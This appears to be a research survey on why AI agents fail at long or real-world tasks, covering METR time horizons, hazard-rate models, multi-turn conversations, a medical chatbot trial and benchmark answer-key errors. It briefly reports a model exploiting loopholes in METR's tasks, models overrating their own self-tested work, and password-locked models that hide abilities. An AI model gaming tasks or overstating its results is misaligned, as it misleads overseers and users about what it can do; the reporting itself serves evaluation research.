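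The researchers ran this on Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, with thinking switched off. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. For it to fall that low by turn 15, accuracy must average about 95.5% or less per turn.

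Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the gains did not appear to shrink within the range tested. More stored knowledge can't explain this, because the dictionary was in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues considered whether a large model works like several small ones voting on each answer, but voting among repeated answers did not reproduce the gain. They decline to derive a scaling law from these results because they had at most four model sizes per family.

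### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The cause might have been the growing length of the text or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha's team rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so a model given a series of wrong sums is likely to add another.

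Increasing model size helped models stay accurate over many turns, but it did not stop errors in the history from lowering their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve this problem either.

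Thinking prevented self-conditioning in Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Their thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the result. Removing the earlier history also helped models that don't think. But discarding history works unusually well for a running total, because a model can recompute the total from the list of words. An agent halfway through repairing a program can't ignore the files it has already changed. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also affects agents on more realistic tests, including GAIA.

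Thinking also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers raised the number of words per turn until accuracy fell below 80%. Without intermediate text, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 handled more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. If each word is an independent step, GPT-5's result requires about 99.99% accuracy per step. These numbers don't apply to ordinary work, where there are many possible actions and a model can often undo a mistake.

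Models have since improved at answering without thinking, too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, without thinking, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such models might pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028.

### Measuring length in human time

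Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, estimate the time instead.
2. Run the agent on each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length in human time.
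4. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% time horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It does not cover everything a professional does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained. The people METR times are also new to the tasks, so an employee who knows the project might need far less time.

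Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, four attempts at the same task would all succeed 6% of the time. With this split, the figure is roughly 35%. But six runs are too few to show that the agent is reliable on a given task, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would still succeed in all six 53% of the time.

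### The newest measurements

METR's estimates have risen from minutes to days in under four years:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

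The first four rows come from January, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models are probably a little high.

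METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025.

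The trend is much more reliable than any single estimate. When METR replaced and added tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the others. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the results also no longer determine the upper end of the curve, so in May, before it added longer tasks, METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

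Cheating can affect a model's measured time horizon more than any of the factors above. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited loopholes in some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as 11 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

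Companies' records of their own work show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed real research tasks unaided:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure the 50% horizon was still below about three hours in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% horizon from such data at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Some of this difference comes from how task length is measured. Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Real tasks are also less clearly specified, and no automatic check determines whether the model succeeded.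 Still, progress on real tasks was also fast, with success at both lengths rising steeply in seven months.

### What happens between 50% and 99%

A 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs a task done right nearly every time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

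Even if METR is right, the 99% horizon could be very short. How short depends on the shape of the curve, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This chance is the hazard rate. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

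S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is reasonably close to the expected third.

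Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The shape parameter k controls how the hazard changes. With k = 1 the formula is the same as Ord's. With k below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the correction and put k at around 0.6 for most models.

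For an agent and a person who both have a 50% horizon of four hours, the three shapes give these chances of success:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k therefore means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. Hamilton thinks the difference suggests that people correct their errors better than models do. A person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while a model continues to fail at a higher rate.

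The data don't show this directly, because they record whether an agent succeeded on tasks of different lengths, not when it failed. A falling hazard can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. In the first hour, 25.5% of attempts fail. Most of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, so only 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second hour, although the risk on each task has not changed. Ord pointed out this effect in the original paper. GPT-5's division into tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves suggests that METR's tasks do vary widely in risk. The low figure for people may similarly come from combining people of different ability.

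### How long until 99%

For an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model puts the 99% horizon at

4 hours × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5) = 3.5 minutes.

The Weibull model with k = 0.6 raises the same ratio to the power 1/0.6, which gives 12 seconds. The two models give the same success rate for four-hour tasks, but the task lengths they predict for a 99% success rate differ by a factor of 17.

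If k stays the same while models improve, all the horizons double together. The wait until the 99% horizon reaches four hours is then the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. The table uses the latest doubling time, 3.6 months. Its last two rows use the kind of curve METR fits, with the steepness implied by two models' 50% and 80% horizons. Those horizons were 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes on the older set of tasks.

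| Curve | 99% horizon now | Doublings to reach 4 hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.5 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 2.2 minutes | 6.8 | 24 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 12 seconds | 10.2 | 37 months |
| METR's curve, as steep as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.6 minutes | 6.5 | 24 months |
| METR's curve, as steep as for Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 seconds | 11.3 | 41 months |

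So if the trend continues, agents would go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time in roughly two to three and a half years. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take about three and a half to six and a half years.

Hamilton's results support the assumption that k stays the same. As models improved, their overall hazard fell by orders of magnitude, but k showed no relationship with model size or capability. This will disappoint anyone who hoped scale would make agents recover from errors as people seem to. But a lower hazard still makes agents more reliable on tasks of a fixed length, so Marcus's objection goes too far. If an agent's 50% horizon grows from one hour to 40, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 98% with a constant hazard, or to 93% with k = 0.6.

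### How little the data say about 99%

We can't tell from METR's measurements which row of the table is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven of them. A further analysis combining the models slightly favoured METR's curve. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information lies, so a good fit there is almost no evidence that a curve is right at very low or very high success rates. Ord estimates that the 99% horizon on the fitted Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's, and calls horizons at this level deeply uncertain.

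The Weibull curve also gives absurd results if taken literally at its extremes. With k = 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of four hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.15 seconds, so they would fail more than 1% of one-second tasks.

METR's 80% figures support its expected trend less strongly than they appear to. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that its curve has only two parameters and can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model gets better at the hardest tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The curve fitted to the middle of the data also determines the 99% horizon, whatever the true failure rate on very short tasks.

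Measuring that failure rate directly would take a great many tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time at one task length, an evaluator needs 299 independent successes with no failures. METR's January set had 228 tasks of all lengths. Hamilton estimates that telling the competing curves apart at 99.99% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and that a few broken ones could change the result. If 1% of the tasks have a faulty scoring program that rejects right answers, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

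### Instructions spread over several turns

People often give an assistant their requirements one at a time, which can also lower its performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math word problems, and split each into pieces. Another model, acting as the user, revealed one piece per turn. The 15 models they tested averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and about 65% when it arrived over several turns.

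Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction. The models could therefore use the information in that form, and did worse because of when it arrived.

Most of the loss was in reliability. When the researchers repeated each conversation, the best runs were only moderately worse than with a single message, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often attempted a full answer before they had all the requirements and filled the gaps with assumptions. When later messages contradicted that answer, they kept patching it instead of starting again.

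This resembles self-conditioning, since in both cases the model's own earlier text causes later errors. But thinking models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others in the study. In Sinha's test, a thinking model could ignore its earlier totals and add up the words again. In a conversation, the user usually wants the earlier draft changed, so there is a reason to keep using that draft, including its wrong assumptions.

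Users can avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation with all their requirements in the first message. This works because it removes the faulty text, as deleting the history did in Sinha's test. The models in Laban's study date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may lose more or less than 25 points. A fair retest would need to repeat each conversation many times, because an average score would not show whether the best runs or the worst had improved.

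## Results when people and organisations use the models

A benchmark gives a model a complete task and marks the answer automatically. In ordinary use, somebody has to describe the task and may leave out a symptom or requirement without knowing it matters. The result may have to meet unwritten standards and fit into existing systems, and then somebody has to check it. Problems at any of these points can make a model that does well on the benchmark much less useful.

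Even well-described work is harder in existing systems. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the data company Snowflake tested coding agents on 65 changes its engineers had already made, nearly all to a codebase of 17 million lines, not counting tests. The agents succeeded in 80% of attempts at changes written only in Java, but in 55% of attempts at changes that also involved C++. Snowflake makes one of the agents it tested, but this comparison doesn't depend on which agent did best.

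Checking takes time that a benchmark score leaves out. Let H be the minutes a person would need to do a task alone, w the minutes spent writing the request and c the minutes spent checking the result. If the person has to start from scratch whenever the model fails, the average time is

w + c + (1 − p)H,

where p is the model's chance of success. This is less than H only if p is above (w + c)/H. For a one-hour task with five minutes of writing and ten of checking, the model saves time if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time. The formula also assumes that the check catches every mistake, which is optimistic when the user is not an expert.

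### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomised trial that measured how much of a model's capability is lost when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

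Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had drawn up the relevant conditions. Chance decided whether a participant got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or joined a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

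| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did no worse on the course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone and in 69% of conversations with participants. Participants left about half of the relevant conditions named in conversation out of their final answers.

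The first loss came partly from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

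The second loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The 95% figure may slightly overstate how well the models did. An answer counted if it included at least one relevant condition, which favoured long lists, and participants' lists were short. Participants were also only acting as patients, and a frightened patient might try harder. But they were given the symptoms in writing, whereas a real patient has to notice them first.

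Tests without human users would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions from MedQA about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

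Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models they tested was a reasoning model. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge can't help much with naming conditions, since the models already did this in 95% of cases on their own. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask better questions or give advice that is easier to follow. The three models differed little when people used them. Llama 3, which was the best at naming conditions without a user, mentioned a relevant condition in conversation less often than Command R+, which was the worst without a user.

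### Asking for what the user left out

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models ask business users for details they may not know to mention. A model builds an agent for a company, for example one that checks suppliers' invoices against their contracts. A second model plays the business user, who describes the job in broad terms and gives details only when asked. The benchmark counts how many of those details the first model gets by asking.

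Claude Opus 5 drew out 65%, the most of any model, followed by Kimi K3 with 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 59%. People drew out 83%, but only two attempted each task. They could also use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so the comparison is between a model alone and a person with access to a model.

Asking more questions was not enough to produce a better agent. People drew out far more requirements than Opus 4.8 did, but their agents averaged 58% over the seven tasks, compared with 54% for the model's, and the model did better on three tasks. The model's average excludes builds that failed completely. Across all models, builds tended to score higher when the model had drawn out more requirements (a correlation of 0.34), mostly because stronger models were better at both asking and building.

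From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of requirements the model drew out by asking questions rose by six points, closing a quarter of the gap with people. The main score rose much more, from 39.9% to 55.7%. It uses the lowest result from three separate builds on each test case, so a high score requires building well every time. Two models are too few to show a trend, but between these two, the ability to build improved faster than the tendency to ask about requirements.

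The models also judged their own work poorly. When told to write their own tests and improve the agent until it passed, they reached a nearly perfect score on those tests in 65% of builds. In the Opus 4.8 builds that left room for improvement, this process raised scores by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 points on the benchmark, so a business that relied on the model's report would have expected about five times the real gain.

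The simulated user is a weakness of the benchmark, since simulated patients did much better than real ones in the medical trial. A model playing a manager has the policy documents and answers every question, while a real manager may have forgotten the rule or never written it down. Both the 65% and the 83% could be lower with real users.

### Code that works but isn't good enough

Before merging a proposed change, the maintainers who run a software project check for qualities that automated tests don't cover, such as readable code and consistency with the rest of the project. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts, they found none that a project could merge as it stood.

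METR then repeated the comparison with real maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste.

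On average, 56% of the models' changes passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%. The gap narrows from 35 points to 24 when METR adjusts for how strictly the maintainers judge human work. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

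METR does not take this as a limit on the models' capability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. But a user who runs a model once and reads only the test results would overestimate how much usable work it has done.

The trend in this gap is harder to interpret. METR found that the merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the gap in points grows as models pass more tests, even if maintainers merge the same share of the passing changes. The pass rate rose from 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest. If the merged share had stayed constant, the adjusted gap would have grown from 14 to 29 points in 15 months, or about 12 points a year. By this measure, maintainers rejected no larger a share of passing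 changes from newer models than from older ones, and perhaps a slightly smaller share. METR considers the trend weak evidence. When it counted only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

The reasons for rejection changed with newer models. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 made fewer code changes that failed the tests and more that worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, then improved mainly on code quality.

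Newer models have faced a stricter test since June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their standards into marking schemes. Each scheme has "blockers", which a change must pass for a maintainer to accept it, and less important criteria. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score. The share of attempts that pass every blocker is therefore at least as high as the average score.

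One task asks for a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of multi-line warnings, and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the new place, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

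On the main set of 100 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% in June. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then raised the standard again:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
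|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

Models that scored almost the same on version 1.1 were up to 22 points apart on version 2.0. The new version has stricter criteria, but its reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code, so the drop in scores may be due as much to longer tasks as to unstated standards. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

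These scores show that models are getting better at producing code a maintainer would accept, but not whether the gap between working code and acceptable code is closing, because a score can also rise when more solutions work. Publishing the share of solutions that pass only the correctness checks would make this clear.

Whole freelance jobs were even harder for agents a year earlier. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its 240 projects to a standard a client would accept. Every model in the table above is newer, so this figure is a baseline and doesn't measure what current agents can do.

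### Whether developers work faster

Usable code has value only if it saves developers more time than they spend requesting, checking and correcting it. According to Fortune, METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

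METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

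Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. But the trial had begun to exclude the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to measure. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

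METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures show, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from recent models as material. The direction of the change is believable because the bias makes AI look less helpful, but the size is unknown. The returning developers may also differ from the six who did not come back, so the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is only a rough comparison of the two generations of tools.

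Estimates without a control group are much higher. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that tasks seven of its own staff did with Claude Code would have taken them 1.5 to 13 times as long without it, and treats this as a soft upper bound on their real gains. People choose to use an agent where it helps most, and may use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

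A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) also relies on self-reports. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Even the lower figures may be too high, because developers in that trial badly misjudged their own speed.

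### Better models or better arrangements

Users already lose less with newer models. The developer trials moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up within a year, FrontierCode scores rose by about 20 points in four months, and Opus 5 asked for more of the missing requirements than Opus 4.8. It is reasonable to expect later models to ask, check and adapt better still. However, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of training scale, because the newer models also differ in post-training, thinking and harnesses. It seems that post-training could teach even a small model to ask users for missing details.

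The opposing view is that much of the loss happens after the model has answered. In the medical trial, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, but in half of those the participant still didn't name one. Experts have the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

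The medical trial doesn't show how much of this a better model could fix. A model could help users choose among two or three suggestions, most of them irrelevant, by identifying which condition is urgent and explaining why. A designer could get a similar effect by making the chatbot collect the main symptoms before it gives advice. Repeating the trial with a current model in the same chat window, and with an old model in a better-designed one, would measure the two effects separately.

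Limits outside the conversation are less sensitive to the model. If a share f of a job consists of work that AI makes s times as fast, and the mix of work stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. A developer who spends half the day writing code, and now writes it eight times as fast, gets through the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because meetings, reviews and decisions would take as long as before.

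People can exceed this limit by spending more of their time on the work that AI speeds up, or by using AI for the rest of the job too. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, researchers' total output must have more than doubled. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and the merge studies give some reason to doubt that it is. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

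Most companies had not seen such gains at the start of the year. A February 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, described in the newsletter rkto, reports a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 90% of firms reported that AI had made no measurable difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years. But executives who used AI did so for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter had not used it at work, so the result reflects low use of the models more than their potential benefit to companies.

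## How to tell which kind of failure occurred

The right remedy for a failure depends on its cause. Search won't help a model that knows a fact but gives it in the wrong format, and no model can fix a wrong answer key. To find the cause, an evaluator can change one condition at a time and see whether the model then succeeds. A sensible order starts with checks that leave the model and the task alone, and ends with further training:

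| Test | What a success shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Check the question and answer key | The model may not have failed at all | Check some of the successes too |
| Repeat the task | It can do the task, but not every time | Success rate from guessing |
| Reword it | The original wording got in the way | Plain reruns of the original |
| Allow thinking | It can do the task with intermediate work | Filler of the same length |
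| Change the answer format or threshold | It had the answer but reported it badly | Chance level in the new format |
| Supply the missing fact | It can use the fact once it has it | An irrelevant fact of the same length |
| Add tools | It can do the task with those tools | Logs of how it used them |
| Fine-tune on separate examples | The skill was within reach of a little training | Held-out tasks, and a weaker model with the same training |

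The control checks whether something other than the ability, such as luck, could have produced the success. If the control rules out other explanations, the success shows that the model can do the task under that condition, but it doesn't prove why the first attempt failed. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) defines the effect of a change as the error rate before it minus the error rate after it. A positive effect shows that the result is sensitive to the change, but the stages of a model's work interact, so a change at one stage can make up for a fault at another. For example, thinking may help a model overcome a confusing prompt.

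A failure never proves that a model lacks an ability, because having the ability means succeeding under some condition, and nobody can test every condition. A failure is stronger evidence of absence when models with the ability usually pass the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have an ability, and models without it never pass. If a model with the ability passes 80% of the time, one failure lowers the probability to 17%, and a second independent failure lowers it to 4%. If a model with the ability passes only 10% of the time, one failure lowers the probability only to 47%. Evaluators can estimate this pass rate by trying the test on models with a known hidden ability, such as the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built.

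### Errors in the answer key

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The other two flights cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The answer key listed $1,628 because it included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel. The agent was therefore graded as failing, and a better model would have been too.

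*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors like this in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. In one, a customer complained about a delayed flight but didn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. Other keys accepted only one of several valid ways to complete the task. *SABER* estimates that the errors capped airline scores at about 70%. It also found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions left out necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to charge.

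They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first without any change to the model. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) warn in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that readers have to separate real progress in agents from corrections of this kind. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists 24 tasks with known problems and offers the other 26 as a cleaner test.

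A second audit, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, 20 of which Cuadron's team had also flagged. Removing the 25 raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Pass^5 on the removed tasks must therefore have averaged about 1.6%, so the agents almost never passed a faulty task in all five attempts.

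Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often. This efficiently finds answer keys that reject right answers, but it can miss keys that accept wrong ones. They blamed the benchmark for a failure only if the agent had followed the written policy and reasonably carried out the customer's request. In addition, either the key had to conflict with the policy or the database, or the request had to have more than one sensible reading. When they gave these rules to GPT-5, it flagged 35 tasks, and the human audit confirmed only about two thirds of them. A model can therefore flag possible benchmark errors, but a person should check them.

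*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a better-controlled procedure. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys, including 60 for questions that all 12 tested models had answered correctly. It wasn't shown the models' answers or which questions they had missed, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer then had to defend the published key, and 125 of the 136 objections survived. Removing those questions raised each model's accuracy by only two to three points, so faulty keys don't always distort scores as badly as they did on τ-bench. But Claude is also a language model, so it may share some of the tested models' mistakes.

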